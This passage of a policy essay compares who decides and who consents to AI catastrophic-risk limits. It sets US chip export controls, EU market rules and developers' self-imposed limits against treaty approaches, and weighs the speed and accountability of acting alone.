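Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would put some of these checks into law. His proposals, as outlined in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), include audits, evaluators inside the companies and a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without human control. That would give an elected government a role that the companies now mostly keep for themselves.

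### Who decides, and who agreed to it

| | Who decides | Who must comply | Who consented | Does catastrophic risk fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US chip controls** | The US government, sometimes with partners | Chip sellers and data centres worldwide | US voters indirectly, and governments that joined an accord | Perhaps, if fewer developers reach the frontier or A uses its lead for safety |
| **EU market rules** | EU lawmakers and the Commission | Companies that sell models in the EU | EU voters indirectly, and companies that choose to sell there | Yes, if developers change how they train and secure models everywhere |
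| **Developers' limits** | The companies | Companies that adopt them | The companies | Yes, if the limits are strict and rivals adopt them too |

The consent column lists C only if it joins an accord or belongs to the EU. Although C can refuse to sign a treaty, it has no way to refuse these decisions. This is partly true of A as well, because European rules may change how its developers work and B's companies choose half of the risk to A's residents.

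This removes one argument for refusing a global limit, namely that without a treaty each state would set its own level. It doesn't make a global limit more legitimate, because A and B could write that limit for themselves and ignore C just as thoroughly.

### The case for acting alone

The most obvious advantage of unilateral rules is speed. The Commerce Department released its chip rule for public inspection on 16 November, and the rule took effect three days later. The 2024 health amendments took fifteen months, and governments have yet to adopt the shipping charge. When a danger changes every few months, adopting a decent rule now may be better than waiting until 2030 for an excellent one.

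A government can also correct its own mistakes. The United States dropped the tier system four months after announcing it, whereas the parties to a treaty might have spent years renegotiating. But another country has little reason to rely on a restraint that one government can lift in a week. The H200 decision reversed years of US policy on sales to China, and a government could abandon a purely domestic risk limit just as quickly.

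The strongest argument is accountability, since American voters can remove a government whose chip policy they dislike. House Democrats are already seeking records on suspected chip diversion through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), and the public can comment on the new rule until 19 January 2027. The European Commission answers to an elected parliament. As Rabkin fears, a treaty body might answer to nobody voters could name.

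That argument works best when the people who vote also bear the consequences. Malaysians can send comments to Washington but can't vote there, and C's residents have no vote on how much danger A's developers create. The companies aren't accountable to any electorate for their limits. OpenAI seems to recognise this, since it says society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

Acting alone is easiest to defend when a government restrains its own developers. If A cut the risk from its territory to 1 in 1,000,000, A's voters would bear the burden and could reverse the decision, and everyone else would be safer. The United States has no federal law that does this. Even if it passed one, the danger from B would remain.
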